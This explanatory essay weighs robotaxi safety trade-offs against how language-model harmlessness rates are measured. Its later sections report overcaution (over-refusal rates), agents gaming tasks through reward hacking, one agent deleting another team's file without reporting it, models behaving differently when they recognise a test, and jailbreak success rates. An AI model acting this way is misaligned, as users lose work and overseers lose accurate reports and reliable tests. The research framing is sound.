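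Avoiding the situation can still cause more deaths than it prevents. In an invented example, a fleet's passengers travel 100 million miles a year on trips that pass through freeway construction zones, with 10 million of those miles inside the zones. Human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles outside the zones, close to the overall American rate for 2024, and 2 inside them. The fleet's rate is 0.24 outside the zones, 80% lower than the human rate, but 5 inside them, two and a half times the human rate.

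| What the company does | Deaths a year in the zones | Deaths a year on the rest of the trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through the zones | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Takes a detour that makes the trips 20% longer | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Refuses the trips, and all the riders use human-driven cars | 0.20 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Refuses the trips, and half the riders stay at home | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

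If every rider switches to a human-driven car, refusing the trips causes about 0.56 extra deaths a year, because those riders lose a safer car for the whole trip when only a tenth of it is dangerous. Offering the detour instead saves about 0.43 lives a year. Some riders might find the detour too slow and drive themselves, but offering it would still save lives as long as fewer than about 43% of riders did so.

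A restriction is therefore most likely to do harm when the dangerous stretch is a small part of a long trip, the cars have no way around it, and the riders would otherwise drive. A company that wants to keep operating then could publish its own version of this table.

### The people who bear the risk

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues that fewer total deaths can still be unethical if one group becomes safer at another's expense. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of cars that reduce deaths among people in vehicles but kill more cyclists, and suggests that society might reject such cars even though they save lives overall.

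Waymo's figures show no such transfer between broad groups, since its injury crashes with cyclists and pedestrians are both far below the human benchmark. The objection is stronger for small groups, such as the children who cross in front of stopped school buses.

Children who wait at bus stops might be safer overall with robotaxis even if the cars were more dangerous there. Suppose a pupil's yearly risk of being seriously injured by a car while on foot is 20 in a million, including 1 in a million at the bus stop. If robotaxis replaced all the human drivers around this pupil, and were ten times as dangerous at bus stops but 80% safer everywhere else, the total risk would fall to 13.8 in a million. But a pupil who is driven everywhere else might face traffic on foot only at the bus stop, and that pupil's risk would rise from 1 to 10 in a million.

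The first pupil still has grounds for complaint. If the robotaxis were merely as safe as human drivers at bus stops, the risk would be 4.8 in a million instead of 13.8. The company can't justify the difference by pointing out that human drivers were worse overall, because the pupil is asking why it doesn't run the same service without the failure.

Neither pupil agreed to be exposed to this risk. People on the street never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so requiring everyone's consent would forbid all driving. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more workable rule, under which everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, but this right can give way if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

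Ordinary driving arguably meets Hansson's condition, since most people impose risks on others by driving and also benefit from it. The exchange is less fair to children at a bus stop, who impose almost no risk on anyone. If a company leaves a failure in place to avoid detours, its passengers and shareholders get most of the benefit. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school-bus times and Waymo refused, so it would be hard to argue that the children exposed to the risk had consented through their representatives.

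### Can anyone avoid adding people up?

Consequentialists judge a policy by its total effects, so a large enough benefit to some people can outweigh any harm to others. Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (not Waymo's John Scanlon) reject this. Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People object to a principle as individuals, so many small complaints don't add up to one large one.

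In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free Jones only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must do so at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

The example suggests that running a fleet may be justified even if leaving its known failure unfixed is not. People whom human drivers would kill if the fleet shut down have as serious a complaint as people whom the failure would kill, and Scanlon allows us to choose between equally serious complaints by counting the people on each side, which favours keeping the fleet. But passengers who lose five minutes to a detour around a bus stop are like the television viewers, and on this view their lost time could not justify a child's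 death, however many of them there were.

This reasoning treats the death as certain, and applying it to every small risk would forbid far too much. Delivery vans give many people a small convenience, and eventually one will help to kill someone. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James, 2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If people may object based on what actually happens to them, contractualists can hardly justify most public policy. If people may object only to the risk they faced beforehand, it is unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

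Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a choice by the risk each person faces beforehand. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, but Frick thinks this choice is permissible because it is the better gamble for every child.

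In another version, doctors know from the children's genes which 1,000 the second vaccine will fail to protect. The expected number of deaths is the same, but those children can reasonably object to the second vaccine, because it means certain death for them and the first would leave them with a bad leg. A failure in an automated car usually falls between these two cases. The company can't name the person the failure will hurt, but it may know that the person will be a child getting off a bus or a worker in a construction zone.

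On Frick's approach, the first pupil would accept the robotaxis over human drivers and the second would not. But if the service could run without the failure, both would prefer that, and their complaint would have to be weighed against that of the passengers, who would have to accept detours. The pupils' complaint isn't obviously stronger, because each child's added risk may be tiny, and people take tiny risks all the time to save a few minutes.

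A consequentialist may protect the children better here, because adding up the risk to thousands of them can justify a precaution that the risk to any one child would not. The passengers' delays add up too, so whether the precaution is justified depends on how many trips it affects and how often the failure would hurt someone.

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, takes the consequentialist side of this dispute and argues that contractualists can't handle risk without making the trade-offs between people that they set out to avoid. Any decision about automated cars supports Fried's point, because even a ban exposes people to a risk they did not choose, that of being hurt by human drivers. These future victims are as real as those of a software failure, though nobody can identify them in advance.

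Fried's argument is persuasive as a defence of running a fleet that is safer than human drivers. It gives much weaker support to a company that wants to leave a failure in place, because a consequentialist also has to count the harm that a cheap repair would prevent. Positive risk balance would not require that repair, but a consequentialist would choose the option that does the least harm.

The two theories differ more over what a company owes people it has already hurt. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories like Frick's can't explain why the victims of a risky but useful practice deserve compensation. If the gamble was fair beforehand, the person who loses it seems to have no complaint. Yet most people would say the company still owes the victim something. A consequentialist can also support compensation, because it helps the victim and makes the company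 pay for its failures.

### Does it matter that the company knows?

Any company with a large enough fleet knows that its cars will eventually hurt someone, since no software is perfect. Carmakers have always known that their cars would injure some people. If foreseeing some injury were enough to make an action wrong, selling any car would be wrong.

A consequentialist can explain much of the moral difference between a known failure and an unknown one by how hard each is to prevent. Finding an unknown failure may take millions of miles of driving, while a company that already knows of a failure only has to repair it. The company also has better evidence that a known failure will recur. On this view, knowledge has no moral weight of its own, but it makes prevention easier and the expected harm more certain, which is usually enough to make it wrong to leave the failure unrepaired.

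Other philosophers give some weight to what an action expresses or aims at. Many hold that causing harm as a foreseen side effect is easier to justify than intending it, and a company that runs a faulty fleet doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, discusses a principle that depends on the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person intended. A company that keeps its cars away from school buses until it has a repair could be trying to keep everyone safe. One that knows about the failure and doesn't take an easy precaution would find that harder to claim.

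On Frick's approach, discovering the failure can also matter because the company then knows which group is in danger, and members of that group can object on their own behalf. Before the discovery, the risk appears to be spread over everyone who uses the roads.

But if companies have a duty to act on the failures they know about, they also have a reason not to look for them. General Motors, for example, never found out what happened in most of its Cadillac steering failures. A company that operates on public roads should therefore have a duty to look for failures as well as to act on the ones it finds.

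### Air bags in the 1990s

American regulators faced a very similar problem with air bags. Scanlon and colleagues cite them as a technology that saved many lives while engineers were still correcting its early designs. The history of air bags supports that, but it also shows how differently benefits and harms can be distributed among people.

An air bag has to inflate before the person reaches the dashboard, so it pushes hardest in its first two or three inches. Early designs were especially forceful because most people who died in crashes in the 1980s were not wearing seat belts, and manufacturers had to pass a 30-mile-per-hour crash test with unbelted dummies. Infants in rear-facing seats sat within inches of the bag, and braking before a crash threw unbelted children towards it. Some short drivers also sat too close to the steering wheel.

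The totals looked good throughout.

| Count up to | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths caused by air bags | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 1,664 | 51 | 31 |
| November 1997 | 2,620 | 87 | 49 |
| January 2009 | 28,244 | 296 | 191 |

By 1996, air bags had saved about 33 people for every one they killed. But nearly all the people they had saved were drivers. On the passenger side, they had saved 164 people and killed 32, of whom 31 were children. NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* projected that if every car had the existing passenger air bags and nothing else changed, each year they would save 714 teenagers and adults and kill 128 children.

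By late 1995, statistical analyses had found that air bags raised the overall risk of death for children up to age 12 while lowering it for teenagers and adults, according to *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006). Children were dying from the force that protected unbelted adults, which is the kind of transfer Lin describes.

NHTSA called the situation a "serious dilemma." It did not ban air bags, but it tried to reduce the deaths they caused even though their average effect was good. It warned parents to put children in the back seat, required stronger warning labels, and in March 1997 changed its crash test so that manufacturers could quickly install less forceful bags.

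From January 1998, NHTSA let owners have an air bag on-off switch fitted if someone who used the car belonged to a group at risk from the air bag. NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) explains why the agency would not allow switches in all new cars. Most people were safer with the air bag on, and putting switches in every car might have done more harm than good. NHTSA had already decided that the people in danger needed a remedy, and it used the average effect on safety to decide how widely to offer it.

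NHTSA also rejected the idea that air bags would inevitably cause such deaths. Its rules had long allowed gentler designs, and in the 1970s General Motors had equipped about 10,000 cars with air bags that inflated in two stages. In 1984, when manufacturers raised concerns about people sitting too close to the air bag, the agency had listed several designs that could help. Most manufacturers still chose bags that inflated with the same force in every crash.

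Before the redesign, NHTSA thought that weaker air bags might raise deaths among unbelted adults by as much as 16%. Kahane later compared cars certified under the new test with those from just before it. The rate at which air bags killed children in low-speed crashes fell 83%, from 353 to 62 deaths per billion vehicle-years, and adults' risk of death in frontal crashes did not change significantly. The redesign largely removed a trade-off between adults and children that had seemed inherent in the technology.

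Parents' behaviour changed as well. In 1996, 78% of those surveyed thought a child of eight or younger could safely ride in front of an air bag, but by 2002 only 18% did, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) required air bags that posed less danger to small women and young children, which manufacturers phased in from the 2003 model year. Confirmed air-bag deaths fell from a peak of 52 in 1997 to one in 2008, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009).

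The repair still came too late for many children. Air bags had killed 191 children by January 2009, and 177 of them died after 1995, when NHTSA had already begun its campaign. Nearly 90% of all air-bag deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998, because the better design did not change the millions of cars already on the road.

A robotaxi company can repair its existing cars much faster. Waymo installed its first school-bus update across its fleet in less than three weeks, although the update did not end the violations. A robotaxi company also has a stronger duty to restrict its cars until a repair works, because the people in danger can do less to protect themselves. Parents could move a child to the back seat, but a pupil crossing in front of a school bus cannot switch off the software in an approaching car.

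## What do harmlessness rates for language models measure?

A language model's harmlessness rate comes from tests, unlike a fleet's crash rate, which comes from driving on public roads. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany new models.

### How developers produce the rate

A harmlessness test starts with requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, grouped by subject, such as weapons, fraud, self-harm or child safety. The requests may be single messages or long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI took difficult requests from its live service and from people who try to make the model misbehave.

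The model then answers each request one or more times. Repetition matters because the model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request one time and comply the next. A grader, usually another language model with written instructions, decides whether each answer is harmful. If it judges h of n answers harmful, the harmlessness rate is 1 − h/n.

A model that refused every request would have a harmlessness rate of 100%. Developers therefore also test models on harmless requests, some of which look suspicious, and report the share refused as a separate over-refusal rate. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high harmlessness rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

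Both rates depend on the instructions and safeguards used with the model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than it did for programmers who used it without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). The website's system prompt includes safety rules. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. They differ only in their safeguards, which are looser for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A harmlessness rate for one could therefore be wrong for the other in those subjects.

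The over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. Outside testers found much higher refusal rates on science and computing tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments, and another group of testers reported that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Both results can be true because the tests covered different subjects.

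### What recent system cards report

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gave harmless answers to 97.84% of single harmful requests, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 99.2%. A difference of 1.4 percentage points sounds small, but it means that the newer model gave nearly three times as many harmful answers. (Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, because of its capabilities.)

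Whether such a difference could be due to chance depends on how many requests were tested. With 1,000 independent requests, the 95% confidence interval around 97.84% would extend about 0.9 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it would extend about 0.3.

Later cards show that newer models don't always improve. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as similar overall to earlier models, but reported that they did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to its website's system prompt had largely fixed this, but those changes don't help people who use the models through another company's product. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than other recent models did, but rarely refused harmless ones.

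*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for reporting such declines quietly under a reassuring headline. It also cites the British government's AI testers, who found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A test of harmful answers wouldn't detect this behaviour, because it occurs while the model is carrying out a task.

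Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often a deliberate attack on a model's safeguards succeeds in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, the rate was 1.4% for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. These are failure rates under attack, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a figure comparable with Anthropic's 97.84%.

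### How often agents cheat

The same tracker shows how far models can differ on a single measure. One of its tests covers reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

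| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Even among Anthropic's models, Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. One developer's good results therefore don't show that language models in general rarely cheat.

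Small differences in the table mean less. Gray Swan averages the results of 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as it would be for 140 independent runs, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance. The models' ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in material the agent was reading.

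How often an agent cheats can depend heavily on what it has seen its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and could see no earlier work by teammates, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for agents working in a team.

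### How this differs from a crash rate

Waymo's passengers decide where its cars drive, so the crash rate reflects the situations those trips involve. Testers decide which requests go into a harmlessness test, and their choices can change the result even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests about fraud and 5% of requests about self-harm. A test with equal numbers of both gives a harmlessness rate of 97.45%. If nine in ten requests are about fraud, the rate is 99.41%.

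Test categories change between models. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two categories on child safety. These changes are sensible, but they can make an overall rate hard to compare with rates in earlier system cards unless the developer also runs the older models on the new test.

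Most harmlessness tests contain a much higher share of dangerous or difficult requests than ordinary use does. This helps find failures, but a rate of 97.84% therefore doesn't imply that about 2% of all conversations go wrong. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of conversations would not give a valid estimate of the harm.

Some users deliberately try to make a language model fail and will try again, unlike most other drivers a robotaxi meets. If attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time and each attempt were independent, 24 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some people are much better at getting past safeguards than others. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages got past a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded.

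### Verdicts instead of injuries

A harmlessness test records a grader's opinion of a text, whereas a crash report records a physical event, though people may dispute how serious it was. Nobody is hurt in the test, and a harmful answer might have no effect or a terrible one if a real user received it.

Graders also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A grader that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would flag about 58 answers, of which only 8 would be harmful. The developer would need people to check the flagged answers, and they still wouldn't find the two harmful answers the grader missed.

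Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and model graders can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program, rather than a human or model grader, can detect whether the agent took one. This makes the measurement more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it can't count other kinds of cheating. It also isn't clear how to do the same for harmful advice, because whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asked.

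A simple harmlessness rate also counts every harmful answer equally, so one that is slightly too detailed lowers the rate as much as one that helps somebody kill. Anthropic separates "failed" from "borderline" answers in some tests, which helps but is still much cruder than the separate rates for injuries, serious injuries and deaths available for cars. A low overall rate of harmful answers can hide a severe failure, just as a low crash rate hid Waymo's behaviour around school buses.

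Human benchmarks are rare too. Developers usually compare a new model with an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Those comparisons can show progress, but not that a model is safer than what people would otherwise use. The right benchmark would differ by subject. For someone in distress it might be a friend, a crisis line or nobody, and for someone with a medical question it might be a search engine or a pharmacist. Researchers would have to put the same requests to those alternatives and grade the replies the same way. For many dangerous requests, there is no obvious human equivalent.

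Reports from actual use avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. A language model sorted them and rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. Like NHTSA's crash reports, the collection counts incidents without measuring exposure, in this case the number of tasks the agents performed. It is useful for finding kinds of failure, but it can't be used to calculate how often they occur.

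### When a model recognises the test

A harmlessness rate is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Models sometimes detect signs of a test, such as an artificial situation or a suspiciously neat set of files, and reason about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming".

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let q be the model's rate of harmful answers in real use, and suppose it recognises a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it behaves normally in the rest, the measured rate is

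q × (1 − a)

Suppose a model responds harmfully in 1 in 1,000 tests, and never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, its real rate of harmful responses is 1 in 100. If it recognises 99%, the real rate is 1 in 10. As with supervised driving, more data of the same kind can't separate the real rate from the share of tests the model recognises.

Some models may behave better when they recognise a test, while others may treat an obviously artificial request as harmless fiction and answer it more freely, so measured harmlessness rates can be too high or too low. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI added a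 similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Using requests from real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which addresses the separate problem of models seeing the questions during training, but a model can still work out that a question it has never seen is part of a test.

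### No harmful answers in 10,000

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 conversations at random from real use, and a perfect grader finds no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion conversations, this result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 harmful answers.

A grader that catches only 80% of harmful answers raises the bound to 375,000 per billion conversations. To lower it to 100 per billion with a perfect grader, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a harmful answer. A computer could grade that many, which is an advantage over driving the equivalent miles. But a grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would still produce 3,000 false alarms, which people would have to check.

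If the 10,000 requests are all dangerous ones, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to dangerous requests of that kind. If these make up one in every 1,000 conversations, a billion conversations contain a million of them, and the bound falls to 300 harmful answers. Converting a harmlessness rate into an amount of harm therefore requires knowing how often people make such requests, which developers seldom publish.

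In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and count because they are rare.

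OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated 91% of the answers as meeting OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000 a week, isn't a sound way to estimate the number of dangerous answers. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, and an answer could fall short of the standard without being dangerous. One person may also have many exchanges with the model in a week, which would raise the number.

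OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standard in this area became 65% less frequent in live traffic. That is close to the 61% reduction in the test, where they fell from 23% to 9%. But we can't tell from a percentage reduction how many inadequate answers remained unless we also know the starting rate. The standard is also partly a matter of judgement. When OpenAI had clinicians rate the model's answers on mental-health subjects, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

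If one in 1,000 of those 1.2 million people had received a seriously harmful answer in a week, that would be 1,200 cases, or about one for every 670,000 weekly users. A test would need about two million randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including even one case, but only about 3,000 if it were aimed at conversations about suicide.

### Forecasting failures from the worst test results

A developer can learn more from a test by estimating how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They called this likelihood the request's elicitation probability.

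They could estimate this by sampling many answers. For a specific harmful text, they could also calculate it directly, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces that make up the harmful text gives the probability of the whole, even when the text is too unlikely to appear in a test.

Most requests have a negligible elicitation probability, so the risk at scale comes mainly from the worst ones. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. They converted each probability p into a score:

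score = −log(−log p)

They found that the highest score among n requests grows roughly linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the highest scores in a small test and extended it to the number of requests expected in use.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the worst request's chance of producing a harmful answer. In an invented example, p is 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The rest of the table applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase.

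| Number of requests | −log p for the worst request | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

An ordinary test that took one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no harmful answers. According to the forecast, a million similar requests would probably include one that the model answers harmfully about 5% of the time.

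Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against tests that used up to 1,000 times as many requests as the forecasts did. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely. It is much less useful for choosing between two models with similar risks, since the measured risk could be 1 in 180 when the forecast is 1 in 18.

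Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion conversations is a factor of a million, far beyond the range over which the forecast was checked. The forecast is also valid only if requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which would no longer be true with a new group of users or a new way of attacking the model. Somebody also has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method can forecast how often a known type of failure will appear but cannot identify unknown types.

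### Estimating very small probabilities directly

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, had studied a more basic version of the problem, which was how to estimate how often a model would produce a particular output when that output was too rare to observe by random sampling. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, so they could find the true probabilities by brute force. They ran about 4.3 billion random samples for each type of input and chose outputs with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The methods they tested could use only about 65,000 samples.

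With that budget, ordinary sampling would miss a one-in-a-million output about 94% of the time. Wu and Hilton tried two other kinds of method.

In importance sampling, testers look for inputs that make the rare output more likely, test them more often than they would naturally occur, and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose an input that causes the failure normally comes up once in a million samples, but the testers make it come up once in ten. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A test of 65,000 samples would produce about 6,500 failures, which together count as 0.065 of a failure. Dividing that by 65,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million.

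The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how often a failure occurs without needing an input that causes it. The researcher records numbers inside the model as it processes ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often they would reach the level at which the model produces the rare output.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. But importance sampling can badly underestimate the risk if the search misses an important group of inputs. Wu and Hilton thought extrapolation might eventually be more useful for failures whose trigger is almost impossible to find by searching.

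These results are hard to apply to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton could write down exactly how likely each input was, which nobody can do for the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Their rare output was also a single word or part of a word, whereas a model can express a harmful answer in countless ways. They showed that estimating such small probabilities is possible in principle, but they used models thousands of times smaller than those now in use.

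Neither paper was designed to handle agents that see each other's work, as they increasingly do in newer systems. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop it from spreading, and agents that had seen a successful cheat later cheated more often on new problems. One rare failure can therefore lead to many more, so a forecast that treats answers as independent would underestimate the number of failures.

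## Can a high harmlessness rate justify deploying a model with a known severe failure?

A developer that knows of a rare but severe failure in its language model can adapt the argument from a fleet's crash rate, using the model's high harmlessness rate to argue for deploying it.

1. The model gives harmful answers less often than whatever people would use instead.
2. That rate already includes the known failure.
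3. Withdrawing or restricting the model would leave people with worse alternatives.
4. Therefore it is acceptable to deploy the model with the failure in it.

### The case for deployment

In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even a small average benefit adds up to a great deal across that many people, and some of them have few alternatives. Someone thinking about suicide at three in the morning may have nobody to call. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer such people to professional help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

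Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose ChatGPT prevents a suicide attempt by 1 in 1,000 of them and causes one by 1 in 10,000. Withdrawing it would then lead to 1,200 more attempts a week and prevent 120. Nobody knows the real rates, and ChatGPT could cause more attempts than it prevents, but a developer is right to count both.

Users who lose one model may also switch to a less safe one. In Gray Swan's tests, attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If OpenAI withdrew its model because of these failures and all its users moved to Google's, such attacks would succeed more often.

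Restrictions also have drawbacks. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's strong biological safeguards among the decisions that cost it a lot commercially. Such safeguards also hinder researchers when a model refuses legitimate questions about biology.

### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 is hard to establish because developers mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer inadequate responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. The technology site The Decoder reported that after an update that October, experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39 to 52% fewer problems than with GPT-4o. These results are a good reason to prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o, but they don't compare either model with the help people could get elsewhere.

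Premise 2 is true only if the tests or the monitoring can detect the failure. Even a detected failure may hardly change the harmlessness rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, according to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise. In OpenAI's tests of such conversations, GPT-5 responded as intended 27% of the time before the October update and 92% afterwards. If those percentages applied to real messages and nothing else went wrong, the update would have reduced failures ninefold but raised the share of all messages handled properly only from 99.993% to 99.999%.

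Contrary to Premise 3, a developer has options besides deploying a model or withdrawing it. The developer can usually keep the previous model running, so the new model's benefit is only its improvement over the old one. The developer can also block one kind of request or send it to a different model, much as Waymo can keep its cars off the freeway.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can give fewer harmful answers and still do more harm.

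### The same rate with a thousand times the harm

Expected harm depends on how often each kind of failure happens and how much damage it does:

expected harm = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

For each kind of failure, f is the number of failures per million answers and s is their average severity. A harmlessness rate uses only the f values. OpenAI's "not_unsafe" measure, for example, records only whether an answer broke the relevant policy.

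Two hypothetical models each give 1,000 harmful answers per million, a harmlessness rate of 99.9%. A minor failure causes $10 of damage and a severe one $10 million, roughly the value American regulators put on preventing one death.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Minor failures per million answers | 1,000 | 999 |
| Severe failures per million answers | 0 | 1 |
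| Expected harm per million answers | $10,000 | $10,009,990 |
| Expected harm per answer | 1 cent | $10.01 |

Model B does about a thousand times as much harm as Model A. If an average answer is worth $1 to the person who receives it, Model A is well worth deploying and Model B is not.

A test of 10,000 random answers would have a 99% chance of missing the severe failure. Trying to improve the harmlessness rate could also lead Model B's developer to prioritize the wrong failures. Eliminating half the minor failures would raise the rate from 99.9% to 99.95% but reduce the expected harm by only 0.05%. The developer could reduce the expected harm by 99.9% by eliminating the severe failure, but this would barely change the rate.

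The example also shows when an imprecise restriction is worthwhile. Suppose a filter stops the severe failure but wrongly blocks 1% of all answers. For every million answers, it would cost users $10,000 and prevent $10 million of harm.

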